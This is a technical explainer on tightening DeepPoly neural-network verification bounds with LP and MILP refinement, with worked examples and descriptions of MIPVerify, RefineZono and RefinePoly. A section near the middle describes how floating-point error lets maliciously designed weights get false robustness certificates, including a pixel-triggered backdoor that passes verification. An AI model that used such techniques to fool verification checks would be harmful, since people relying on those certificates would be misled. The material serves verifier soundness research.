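# Refining DeepPoly bounds with linear programming, MILP and spurious-region guidance

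## What does DeepPoly compute, and where does it lose precision?

DeepPoly is a method for proving that a neural network satisfies a property on every input in a region. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced it and applied it to image classifiers with up to 88,500 hidden neurons. DeepPoly is a form of abstract interpretation that pushes the whole set of inputs through the network at once, keeping a few linear inequalities on the values each neuron can take. These inequalities always hold for the values the network can actually produce, but they usually allow other values too. If any of those extra values violate the property, DeepPoly ends without an answer even when the property is true.

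Refinement means using more computation to tighten the inequalities and then trying the proof again. Most refinement methods solve either a linear program (LP) or a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). An LP minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. A MILP is an LP in which some variables must take integer values, so it can state exactly whether a ReLU is on or off by using a variable that can only be 0 or 1.

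### Robustness, margins and what a proof is worth

Each layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds a constant to each (the affine step), then applies ReLU(x) = max(x, 0) to every result. A classifier outputs one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score.

Verifiers most often try to prove local robustness. If each pixel of a correctly classified image x₀ may change by at most ε, the possible images form a box, which the literature calls an L∞ ball. The network is robust on this box if it gives every image inside it the same label. Checking the images one by one is infeasible. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

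Verifiers treat robustness as a minimisation problem. For each wrong label, the margin is the correct label's score minus that label's score. In Roth's (2021) formulation, from *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, the network is certifiably robust when the minimum of every margin over the box is positive. Verifiers do not need the exact minimum, since a proven lower bound above zero for each margin is enough.

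DeepPoly is sound, meaning that everything it certifies is true, but incomplete, meaning that it fails to certify some true properties. Its bounds enclose the real values, so a positive lower bound on a margin proves that the margin is positive. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because the true margin may be negative or the bound may be loose. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explanations with formal guarantees, calls this outcome a "don't know" state. Complete verifiers exist, including MILP solvers, but exact certification is NP-complete. According to Roth, Reluplex, an early exact verifier, can take several hours on a single data point for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden neurons.

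DeepPoly often returns "don't know" when the boxes are large. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, ran it on 50 MNIST images for each of four fully connected networks, with radii they chose to be very challenging. It proved robustness for 14, 19, 14 and 25 of the 50 images. Their refinement of DeepPoly proved more on all four networks, so many of the failures came from loose bounds rather than from networks that weren't robust on those images.

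Soundness applies only to the function that the verifier analyses, which may differ from the program that runs. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* accounts for rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Yang and colleagues ignore floating-point error in their version because sound linear programming did not scale in their experiments. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits differences between a full-precision model and its deployed version to mislead every sound verifier known to the paper's authors.

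### Two linear bounds and an interval

For each neuron, DeepPoly stores one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, both in terms of earlier neurons, and a numeric interval [l, u] that provably contains the neuron's value. It treats the input and output of a ReLU as two separate neurons. For a weighted sum, both linear bounds equal the sum itself, so affine steps are represented exactly and all the approximation happens at the ReLUs.

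How DeepPoly handles a ReLU depends on the interval [l, u] of its input x. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and y = x. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and y = 0. In both cases the ReLU is called stable, and DeepPoly represents it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and DeepPoly loses precision because two linear bounds cannot exactly represent a graph with a kink at zero.

The tightest convex set around the kinked graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

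y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

DeepPoly keeps the upper bound unchanged and only one of the two lower bounds, whichever leaves the smaller area between the bounds. That area is u(u − l)/2 with y ≥ 0 and |l|(u − l)/2 with y ≥ x, so DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0 when u ≤ |l| and y ≥ x otherwise. Any line λx with λ between 0 and 1 would also be a sound lower bound, and later methods optimise this slope. Roth notes that DeepPoly's rule makes it equivalent to CROWN, a verifier that other researchers developed separately.

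Singh and colleagues keep only one of the two valid lower bounds on each ReLU output because DeepPoly computes its intervals by substituting bounds. If a neuron is the sum of two ReLU outputs with two lower bounds each, substitution gives four lower bounds for the sum. With p positive coefficients it gives 2^p, and the number grows rapidly as the analysis moves through the layers, whereas keeping one lower bound per neuron always gives one.

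### Back-substitution

The simplest way to get the interval of a weighted sum would be to plug in the intervals of its terms. This is sound but crude, since it lets every term take its worst value at once, even when no single input could produce all those values together. DeepPoly uses back-substitution. To find a lower bound for a neuron, it takes the neuron's linear expression and replaces each earlier neuron with a positive coefficient by its lower linear bound, and each one with a negative coefficient by its upper linear bound. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + b of the inputs, and its minimum over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε has a closed form:

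a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

Upper bounds work the same way with the roles exchanged.

An example from the DeepPoly paper shows the benefit. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each ReLU input ranges over [−2, 2], so p and q both lie in [0, 2], and adding the intervals gives p + q ≤ 4. DeepPoly's linear upper bounds are p ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and q ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. When DeepPoly adds these, x₂ cancels, leaving p + q ≤ x₁ + 2. Since x₁ ≤ 1, this gives p + q ≤ 3, while the true maximum is 2.

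DeepPoly repeats this substitution for every neuron in every layer, and the computation for one neuron grows with the number of layers and with the square of the widest layer's size. Stopping the substitution early saves time but loosens the bounds. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) varied the number of layers that DeepPoly substitutes through. On networks with standard training, precision generally kept improving as layers were added. On networks trained against adversarial inputs (PGD training), it improved at first and then levelled off.

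According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), the intervals also determine which neurons are stable and fix the linear relaxation in the layers that follow. A loose interval early in the network therefore reduces precision both at its own ReLU and in every interval that DeepPoly computes through it. Roth warns that the error can grow from layer to layer, particularly in deep networks.

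### A true property that DeepPoly cannot prove

Yang and colleagues illustrate the failure with a network that one can work through by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ again lie in [−1, 1], and the outputs are

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5).

The property is y₂ − y₁ > 0, so y₂ corresponds to the correct label's score and y₂ − y₁ is the only margin.

Write x₃ = x₁ − x₂ and x₄ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 for the two ReLU inputs. The interval of x₄ is [0.5, 4.5], so its ReLU is stable and y₂ = x₄ exactly. The interval of x₃ is [−2, 2], so the other ReLU is unstable. Both candidate lower bounds leave the same area here, and in a tie the rule takes zero:

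0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1.

DeepPoly treats the margin as one more neuron and back-substitutes it as a whole. (Subtracting the intervals of y₂ and y₁ would give only 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.) Since y₁ has a negative coefficient in y₂ − y₁, its upper bound goes in:

y₂ − y₁ ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 2.5) − (0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1) = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5.

The box has centre 0 and radius 1, so the minimum is 1.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5. DeepPoly cannot certify the property.

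The property is nevertheless true. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin equals 2x₂ + 2.5, which is at least 0.5. Where x₁ < x₂, it equals x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, which is above 0.5. The true minimum is therefore 0.5, which occurs whenever x₂ = −1.

The bound of −0.5 comes from the corner x₁ = x₂ = −1. There x₃ = 0, and the real network outputs y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.5. The linear upper bound allows y₁ = 1 at the same point, which lowers the margin by 1, to −0.5. The outputs y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.5 satisfy all of DeepPoly's inequalities at that corner, but the network never produces them there.

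### Three places where precision goes

In a ReLU network, DeepPoly loses precision only at unstable ReLUs, and there tend to be many of them. Yang and colleagues counted them for three MNIST images, using the largest box that their refinement could verify for each image. In a network with nine hidden layers of 200 neurons, DeepPoly left between 877 and 987 of the 1,800 ReLUs unstable. Later methods address three sources of imprecision at these neurons: intervals that are too wide, the lower bound that DeepPoly drops, and the treatment of each ReLU on its own.

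The triangle's base runs from l to 0 and its height is u, so its area is |l|u/2. Halving both l and u cuts the area to a quarter, and if either is zero, the ReLU is stable and the area is zero. The upper bound is loosest at x = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the bound allows |l|u/(u − l).

In the running example this overshoot is the whole story. Back-substituting with a general interval [l, u] for x₃ gives a lower bound of 0.5 − |l|u/(u − l) on the margin, so the proof goes through as soon as the overshoot falls below 0.5:

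| Interval of x₃ | Triangle area | Overshoot at x₃ = 0 | Lower bound on y₂ − y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| [−1, 2] | 1 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| [−0.5, 2] | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| [0, 2] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the top row is sound for all inputs, because x₃ reaches both −2 and 2 inside the box. The rows below it hold only for inputs whose x₃ falls in the narrower interval, so a method that uses them must show that the remaining inputs cannot violate the property, or handle those inputs separately. In deeper networks, the intervals are often much wider than the true ranges. Take the sum p + q from before, which has a proven upper bound of 3 and a true maximum of 2, and let the next layer compute ReLU(p + q − 2.5). The input of this ReLU never exceeds −0.5, so the ReLU is always off, but DeepPoly computes the interval [−2.5, 0.5] and treats the neuron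 as unstable.

Narrowing the input interval always gives a triangle relaxation that lies inside the old one. DeepPoly's relaxation does not have this guarantee, because its choice of lower bound can change. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the interval shrinks from [−2, 3] to [−2, 1], and DeepPoly's lower bound changes from y ≥ x to y ≥ 0. The point x = 1, y = 0 violates the bounds for the wide interval but satisfies those for the narrow one. The area of the relaxation still falls from 5 to 1.5, but a bound later in the network may get worse, and a refinement method that reruns DeepPoly must account for this.

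The dropped lower bound made no difference in the running example, since the margin uses only the upper bound of y₁. It does matter when a later neuron's bound depends on the lower bound of y. Suppose x has the interval [−2, 2], DeepPoly has kept y ≥ 0 for y = ReLU(x), and a later neuron computes y − x. (A network can carry x forward by adding a large enough constant before a second ReLU.) The real value of y − x is never negative. DeepPoly's bound is y − x ≥ −x ≥ −2, whereas the discarded inequality y ≥ x would have given 0. DeepPoly chooses between the two inequalities by area, regardless of how later neurons use y, so it sometimes keeps the wrong one. An LP can keep both, because the solver handles all the inequalities together instead of substituting one into another.

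Even the full triangle at every ReLU leaves an error in the bound on p + q. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLU inputs equal 1 and both true outputs are 1, but each triangle allows an output of 1.5, which gives the bound of 3. The two inputs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, add up to 2x₁, so they cannot both be close to 2. The triangles miss this dependency because each relates one ReLU's output only to that ReLU's input. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues attribute the loss to these missing dependencies within a layer in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, call this limit on precision the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to any method that relaxes ReLUs one at a time, however tight its starting intervals, unless those intervals make the ReLUs stable.

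## How does solving an LP or a MILP tighten one neuron's bounds?

DeepPoly's back-substitution often gives a neuron a wider interval than the range of values it can actually take. A solver can narrow this interval by computing the neuron's smallest and largest values under constraints that describe the part of the network feeding it. DeepPoly then continues with the narrower interval.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) built this refinement into a verifier called RefineZono in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*. RefineZono is based on DeepZ, which, like DeepPoly, pushes a whole set of inputs through the network in one pass but describes the set with a different family of shapes. They pointed out that the same refinement would help DeepPoly, whose ReLU bounds also depend on the interval of the ReLU's input. RefinePoly is the version built on DeepPoly.

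### Two optimisation problems per neuron

Suppose the neuron v is a weighted sum in layer k. A set of constraints φ(k) describes the network up to that layer:

- each input lies between its lower and upper limit;
- each weighted sum equals the weights times the previous layer's values, plus the constant;
- each ReLU output equals max(0, x), where x is the ReLU's input.

The refined interval [l′, u′] comes from two problems:

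l′ = min v subject to φ(k),
u′ = max v subject to φ(k).

The unknowns are the network's inputs and every neuron up to v. If the solver handles φ(k) exactly, l′ and u′ are the true minimum and maximum of v over the input box. The solver may instead use weaker constraints that admit extra points. Adding points cannot raise the minimum or lower the maximum, so the interval still contains every value v can take.

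A layer with p neurons needs 2p such problems. They use only the intervals of earlier layers, so a verifier can solve them in parallel. The first layer of weighted sums needs none. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that interval arithmetic is already optimal there, because the inputs vary independently.

### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

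The only constraint in φ(k) that an LP cannot express is y = max(0, x). When the ReLU is stable the constraint reduces to y = x or y = 0, which is linear. For an unstable ReLU with l < 0 < u, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ x,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 turns the last inequality into y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x, and y ≥ 0 then forces x to be non-negative. Setting a = 0 turns the third inequality into y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x forces x to be non-positive. So a = 1 means the ReLU is on and a = 0 means it is off. At x = 0 both settings give y = 0. The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, however loose.

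An LP solver cannot handle the condition that a is 0 or 1, so one relaxes it to 0 ≤ a ≤ 1. To see what this allows, fix x and ask how large y can be. It must stay below both u·a and x − l(1 − a). As a grows from 0 to 1, the first expression rises and the second falls, so the best choice of a makes them equal:

u·a = x − l(1 − a), which gives a = (x − l)/(u − l).

The largest possible y is therefore u(x − l)/(u − l). Together with y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, which do not involve a, this upper bound gives exactly the triangle relaxation. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) give a similar proof in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* and call the result folklore. We can therefore remove a from the LP, leaving three inequalities per unstable ReLU. The triangle is the tightest convex set around one ReLU, so no other encoding of a single ReLU could have a tighter relaxation.

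DeepPoly uses two of the triangle's three sides. Every point inside the triangle satisfies DeepPoly's inequalities, so an LP bound computed from the same intervals is never looser than DeepPoly's.

### How the new interval re-enters DeepPoly

DeepPoly keeps the tighter of the old and new value at each end of the interval and then treats the ReLU as usual. If the new interval makes the ReLU stable, its relaxation no longer loses precision. If the ReLU is still unstable, its upper bound becomes u′(x − l′)/(u′ − l′), which lies below the old line across the whole narrower interval. This also tightens the bounds of later neurons, because their back-substitution uses this line.

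In the earlier example, DeepPoly's interval for the neuron p + q − 2.5, where p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), was [−2.5, 0.5]. Solving a MILP shows that p + q never exceeds 2, so the interval becomes [−2.5, −0.5] and the next ReLU always outputs 0. The new interval holds for every input in the box, so no inputs need separate treatment.

However, a refined interval helps DeepPoly only if it changes the ReLU's linear bounds. Suppose the next layer applies ReLU to s = p + q instead. DeepPoly's interval for s is [0, 3], and a MILP narrows it to [0, 2]. The ReLU was already stable, so its output is s with either interval. If a later neuron computes s − 2.2, back-substitution replaces s with p + q and gets the old upper bound of 3 for s, so the later neuron's upper bound is 0.8. Using the refined bound s ≤ 2 would lower this to −0.2 and prove that the later neuron is never positive. An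 LP or MILP for the later neuron proves this if the verifier adds the refined intervals to its constraints.

Singh and colleagues work through a small network in which this matters. The inputs lie in [0, 1]. Write t = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The second layer computes t + 1 and t − 1, and the two outputs are

A = 2(t + 1) + ReLU(t − 1) + 1.25,  B = (t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1) + 1.

The property to prove is A > B. DeepZ alone gives A ≥ 1.65 and B ≤ 3.6, which does not prove it. Its intervals for the second layer are [0.5, 3] and [−1.5, 1]. A MILP raises the lower bounds to 1 and −1, because t is never negative. With these tighter intervals, DeepZ gives A ≥ 1.75 and B ≤ 3.5, which is still not enough. An LP for the third layer then gives A ≥ 3.25 and B ≤ 3, which proves the property. With the unrefined second-layer intervals, the same LP would give only A ≥ 2.25.

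DeepPoly does not need a solver in this example, because it back-substitutes the margin A − B as a whole and gets a lower bound of 0.75. The example only illustrates how refinement works.

### Which losses an LP repairs, and which need a MILP

DeepPoly cannot verify the running example. The margin is y₂ − y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 − y₁, where y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and DeepPoly's lower bound on it is −0.5. A verifier can treat the margin as one more neuron and minimise it with a solver.

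The LP returns −0.5 again, at the same corner x₁ = x₂ = −1, where the relaxed encoding still allows y₁ = 1 with a = 0.5. Adding the lower side of the triangle that DeepPoly leaves out does not help, because the margin is lowest when y₁ is largest, and DeepPoly already uses the triangle's upper side. Refining the hidden neuron x₁ − x₂ does not help either, since its interval [−2, 2] is already exact.

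In the MILP, a must be 0 or 1. These values give the two cases of the earlier hand calculation, x₁ ≥ x₂ when a = 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ when a = 0. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the MILP returns 0.5 and proves the property.

An LP can beat DeepPoly when the dropped lower bound matters. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let

p = ReLU(x),  q = ReLU(x + 1),  z = p − 0.5q.

The input of q lies in [0, 2], so q = x + 1 and z = p − 0.5x − 0.5. To bound z from below, DeepPoly needs a lower bound on p. If it uses p ≥ 0, it gets z ≥ −0.5x − 0.5, which is −1 at x = 1. If it uses p ≥ x, it gets z ≥ 0.5x − 0.5, which is −1 at x = −1. Each bound is loose at a different end of the interval, but DeepPoly has to use the same one for all inputs. The LP keeps both inequalities, which rules out z = −1 at either end and gives a minimum of −0.5 at x = 0. This is the true minimum.

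| Quantity | DeepPoly | LP | MILP (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on y₂ − y₁ | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower bound on z | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Upper bound on p + q, with p and q as in the earlier example | 3 | 3 | 2 |

An LP recovers the precision DeepPoly loses by dropping one side of each triangle. It keeps the triangle's overshoot and still treats the ReLUs of a layer separately, which is why it gets 3 for p + q. A MILP removes both errors, but only for the neuron whose bounds it computes. Once DeepPoly resumes, it again bounds each unstable ReLU on its own, and the dependencies the MILP captured affect later layers only through that neuron's interval.

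### Stopping the solver early, and the cost of depth

A MILP solver minimises by branch and bound. It first solves the LP relaxation, in which each binary variable can take any value from 0 to 1. It then picks one binary variable, creates one subproblem where it is 0 and another where it is 1, solves their relaxations, and continues splitting. Each relaxation's optimal value is a lower bound on the objective value of every solution in its subproblem. The solver therefore always has a proven lower bound on the whole problem, which is the lowest bound among the unfinished subproblems, or the value of the best solution found so far if that is lower.

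If time runs out, the verifier can use this proven bound as l′, which is sound but looser than the true minimum. It must not use the best solution found so far, because that is the value of v at one input, and another input may give a lower value. For u′, the verifier uses the proven upper bound on the maximum of v. In the running example, a solver stopped after the first relaxation returns −0.5, which is sound but too loose to help. Solving the two subproblems raises the bound to 0.5.

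An interrupted LP needs more care because the solver may not yet have a valid bound. Some LP algorithms move from one feasible point to a better one, and the value at a feasible point can understate the neuron's maximum or overstate its minimum. Algorithms that work on the dual problem have a valid bound throughout. If the solver has no valid bound when it stops, DeepPoly's own interval can still be used.

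The problem for a neuron in layer k includes all earlier layers, so problems for deeper neurons have more variables and more unstable ReLUs, and take longer to solve. Liao and colleagues bound the computation for a MILP with K binary variables by that of 2^K LPs. With 20 unstable ReLUs, that is about a million LPs, although solvers normally discard most branches without solving them. Intervals also tend to be wider in deeper layers, which makes more ReLUs unstable and the relaxations weaker, so the solver discards fewer branches. Singh and colleagues therefore use MILP for early layers and LP, which is faster to solve, for later ones.

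In a network with nine hidden layers of 200 neurons, refining every neuron after the first layer means solving 3,200 problems. Singh and colleagues report that RefineZono verified some images on a network of this size in 14 minutes, while Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier did not finish on them within several days.

A full MILP can still fall short when given more time. Liao and colleagues gave one a limit of 10,000 seconds per image on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. It verified 40% of the images and took 6,100 seconds on average, although attacks had shown only about 10% to be non-robust. On an output neuron of a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs, they ran a full MILP with several time limits of up to 2,000 seconds. An encoding with binary variables for only a few chosen ReLUs gave a better bound at every limit and reached it more than ten times faster.

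### From interval arithmetic to LP to MILP

Tjeng and colleagues used solvers to tighten intervals before RefineZono did, but for a different purpose. Their complete verifier, MIPVerify, encodes the whole network as one MILP, and tighter intervals make that MILP easier to solve by removing binary variables and strengthening the relaxations.

Computing the intervals also takes a lot of computation, so MIPVerify does it in stages, which its developers call progressive bounds tightening. For each ReLU input, it starts with interval arithmetic. If the upper bound is at most 0 or the lower bound is at least 0, the ReLU is stable and MIPVerify stops, because a tighter interval would not simplify that ReLU's encoding. Otherwise, it solves an LP for the upper bound and checks again. If the ReLU is still unstable, it solves another LP for the lower bound. The developers noted that methods between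 interval arithmetic and LP in computation and tightness could serve as further stages, and DeepPoly fits that description.

On an MNIST classifier whose training made it easy to verify, MIPVerify with all optimisations on spent 3.44 seconds per image on the intervals and 0.08 seconds on the final MILP. When it went straight to LPs, the intervals took 7.66 seconds and the MILP was no faster. The tightness of the intervals mattered much more than the time spent on them. When MIPVerify computed intervals for all valid images instead of only those in the box around the given image, the final MILP took 56.47 seconds, and the solver explored about 650 subproblems on average instead of about two. Most ReLUs in this kind of network are stable, which is how MIPVerify could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

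The 2017 paper stops at LP. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi et al., 2021) describes a third stage in MIPVerify, which starts solving the full MILP for a variable but stops early. RefineZono uses the same solvers but starts from DeepZ. It is meant to help a fast incomplete analysis succeed, and it never has to solve the whole network exactly.

### When the solver's arithmetic is wrong

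Everything so far assumes that the solver returns correct bounds. Commercial solvers compute in floating point, so their "proven" bounds can be slightly wrong. DeepPoly avoids this by rounding its own bounds outwards. According to its documentation, *ERAN*, the ETH Zurich tool that contains DeepPoly, RefineZono and RefinePoly, is floating-point sound except for the LP and MILP solver that RefineZono and RefinePoly use. Switching from DeepPoly to RefinePoly therefore gains precision but loses this guarantee. DeepSRGR, the refinement tool of Yang and colleagues, does not offer the guarantee either. Newer methods that rely on the same solvers have the same problem. For example, Liao and colleagues compute their bounds with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

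Usually the error is tiny. Suppose the largest value of a ReLU input is 10⁻⁹ and the solver reports −10⁻⁹. DeepPoly then sets the output to 0 when it can be 10⁻⁹. This is harmless unless later layers multiply the error by a very large number, or the proof succeeded by a margin of about the same size. Researchers have built false proofs in both ways.

Zombori and colleagues designed a small network with very large weights, in which one neuron has the exact maximum ω − ω + 1 = 1. In double precision, ω + 1 rounds to ω once ω is larger than 2⁵³, so adding the 1 before the ω terms cancel gives 0. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, which changes the label for part of the input range. They ran MIPVerify with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK on 500 variants of the network, using 17 values of ω from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰ for each. All three solvers wrongly reported, every time, that no input changes the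 label.

Anyone inspecting the weights would notice numbers this large, so the researchers spread ω over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights. MIPVerify was still wrong in every case with ω above 2⁵⁴. The researchers also showed how to attach such a network to an MNIST classifier as a backdoor. The combined network passes verification like the original, but a bright top-left pixel triggers behaviour the attacker chose. Adding a tiny perturbation to the weights defeats this attack, though they expect that other attacks exist. The attack requires someone to design the network maliciously. DeepPoly's directed rounding would not have produced this false proof, because its bounds would have to include the true value 1.

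In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took ordinary, adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, left them unchanged, and looked for images that MIPVerify could only just certify. They darkened each image step by step until a further change in brightness of less than 10⁻⁷ would have made the certificate fail. They then used the verifier to find the input in the box that came closest to being misclassified, and randomly changed its pixels by around 10⁻⁷. They tested 32 images per dataset on five PyTorch implementations, 320 cases in all. In 82 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10, they found an image inside the certified box that the implementation misclassified. The attack succeeded most often against the implementation with the fastest but least accurate convolution algorithm.

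These are hand-picked borderline images, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a certificate for an ordinary photograph is wrong. The errors also come partly from the network's own rounding, which a perfect solver would not remove. CROWN, the verifier equivalent to DeepPoly, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened borderline versions. Its bounds are too loose to certify an image that is barely robust, and this slack protects it from small numerical errors. Refinement uses up the slack to certify cases where the margin is small. The protection also fails when an attacker controls the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN gave a false certificate.

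Jia and Rinard reject verifying a slightly larger box than needed or demanding a margin above some threshold, because nothing guarantees that the numerical error stays below the chosen allowance, and an attacker can rescale the scores. They also consider exact solvers that compute with rational numbers. These would have to handle the enormous amount of arithmetic in a neural network, and every interval in the encoding would have to be computed exactly too. The proof would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no common deep-learning library provides.

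The more practical repair is to recompute the bound from the solver's answer in a way that cannot overstate it. Jia and Rinard point to a technique of this kind that Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published in 2004. Write the LP as minimising c·v subject to Av ≥ b, where v now stands for all the variables and each vᵢ has a finite interval [lᵢ, uᵢ]. Along with its answer, the solver returns a list of multipliers w, one per constraint. Take any w ≥ 0, whether or not it is optimal, and let r = c − Aᵀw. Then

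c·v = w·(Av) + r·v ≥ w·b + Σ min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢuᵢ).

The right-hand side contains no unknowns and is a valid lower bound for every w ≥ 0. If the solver's w is slightly off, the bound is slightly weaker but still valid. The verifier can therefore use the solver's multipliers without trusting the solver, and only has to evaluate this formula with careful rounding. The formula needs a finite interval for every variable, and DeepPoly has already computed one for every neuron.

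The second example shows the effect. Put a multiplier μ between 0 and 1 on p ≥ x and 1 − μ on p ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities with these weights gives p ≥ μx, so z ≥ (μ − 0.5)x − 0.5, whose minimum over [−1, 1] is

−0.5 − |μ − 0.5|.

The optimal μ = 0.5 gives the exact bound of −0.5. If a solver returns μ = 0.501 instead, the bound is −0.501. DeepPoly can only choose μ = 0 or μ = 1, and both give −1.

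For a MILP, the verifier has to do this for every subproblem that the solver closed, and the weakest of these bounds holds for the whole problem. Subproblems that the solver discarded as infeasible need a separate check. With c = 0, a right-hand side above zero proves that no point satisfies the constraints. Jia and Rinard wrote in 2020 that exact or conservative MILP solvers were slow and that nobody had applied them to neural networks. They add that the arithmetic used to produce the encoding must also be conservative, and that the result depends on how the deployed network computes, so an optimised convolution routine or a lower-precision chip can invalidate it.

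Quantisation avoids the problem. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, so the network that runs matches the encoding. Jia and Rinard note that training and verifying such networks had been studied much less than the real-valued case.

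## Which neurons does RefinePoly re-solve, and what does it gain for the time?

Refining every neuron takes thousands of solver calls per image, so the designer of a refinement method must choose which neurons to refine, whether each call solves an LP or a MILP, and how long it may run. Singh, Gehr and colleagues made these choices for RefineZono in 2019, and RefinePoly makes the same ones with a few changes. Most of the published measurements are of RefineZono, so they are only indirect evidence of what refinement adds to DeepPoly.

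### What the names cover

RefineZono refines DeepZ, which describes the neurons' possible values with a zonotope. Each neuron equals a constant plus a weighted sum of noise terms that range over [−1, 1]. Neurons that share a noise term vary together, so DeepZ, like DeepPoly, keeps some of the dependencies between neurons. RefineZono also stores an interval for each neuron, and the solver tightens these intervals.

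ETH Zurich describes RefinePoly in ERAN's documentation as DeepPoly combined with LP and MILP refinement and with joint relaxations, which constrain several ReLUs of a layer together. It cites a 2019 paper for RefinePoly in which Singh and colleagues call their verifier kPoly, and ERAN now takes the joint relaxations from kPoly's successor, PRIMA. However, *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2021) plots RefinePoly and kPoly as separate methods in a chart comparing verifiers. A result labelled "RefinePoly" may therefore include joint relaxations or leave them out.

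Two fully connected MNIST networks, 6×100 and 9×200, have five and eight hidden layers, as Müller and colleagues point out. Papers from 2021 onwards use the names 5×100 and 8×200 for them. The RefineZono paper also uses the name 5×100, but for a different network that was trained for robustness. The 2019 names, 6×100 and 9×200, appear below.

### Which layers get a MILP

The user of RefineZono divides the network's layers into three blocks. In the first block, RefineZono computes new intervals with MILPs that stop at a time limit, and in the second it uses LPs. In the third, DeepZ computes the intervals without a solver, but they still benefit from the tighter intervals earlier in the network. Any of the blocks can be empty.

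For the fully connected MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues used MILPs in layers 2 to 4 and LPs in all later layers, so the third block was empty. They left convolutional layers unrefined because those layers have so many neurons. In convolutional networks, they refined only the fully connected layers at the end, with MILPs in three cases and with LPs for ConvSuper, the largest network at 88,500 neurons. For each network, they tried several settings and reported RefineZono's results with the one that best balanced precision and time.

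### Which neurons go first

Within a layer, RefineZono ranks the neurons before it calls the solver:

1. It discards every neuron whose upper bound is zero or less, since the next ReLU turns that neuron into 0 anyway. The remaining neurons are the candidates.
2. It ranks the candidates by the width of their interval, u − l, with the widest first.
3. If a fully connected layer follows the ReLU, it also ranks them by the sum of the absolute values of their outgoing weights, with the largest first.
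4. It adds the two ranks. The neurons with the smallest sums have the highest priority.
5. A fraction θ of the layer's neurons, taken from the top of this order, gets a solver call with time limit T.
6. The next fraction δ gets a shorter limit, which is β times the average time that the solver needed in step 5. The factor β lies between 0 and 1.

The first criterion favours neurons whose bounds may be very loose, and the second favours neurons whose looseness has a large effect on the next layer. The following made-up layer of five neurons shows how the two combine when θ and δ are both 0.4:

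| Neuron | Interval | Width (rank) | Sum of outgoing weights (rank) | Rank sum | Time limit | Triangle area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [−0.1, 5.9] | 6 (1) | 2 (3) | 4 | full | 0.295 |
| B | [−2, 2] | 4 (2) | 5 (1) | 3 | full | 2 |
| C | [−1, 2] | 3 (3) | 3 (2) | 5 | short | 1 |
| D | [1, 3] | 2 (4) | 1 (4) | 8 | short | 0 |
| E | [−6, −1] | discarded | | | none | 0 |

Neuron A comes before C, although C has a triangle relaxation more than three times as large and larger outgoing weights. Width is a crude measure of the precision lost at a ReLU because a very wide interval can barely cross zero. One advantage of refining A is that the solver only has to raise its lower bound by 0.1 to make the ReLU stable.

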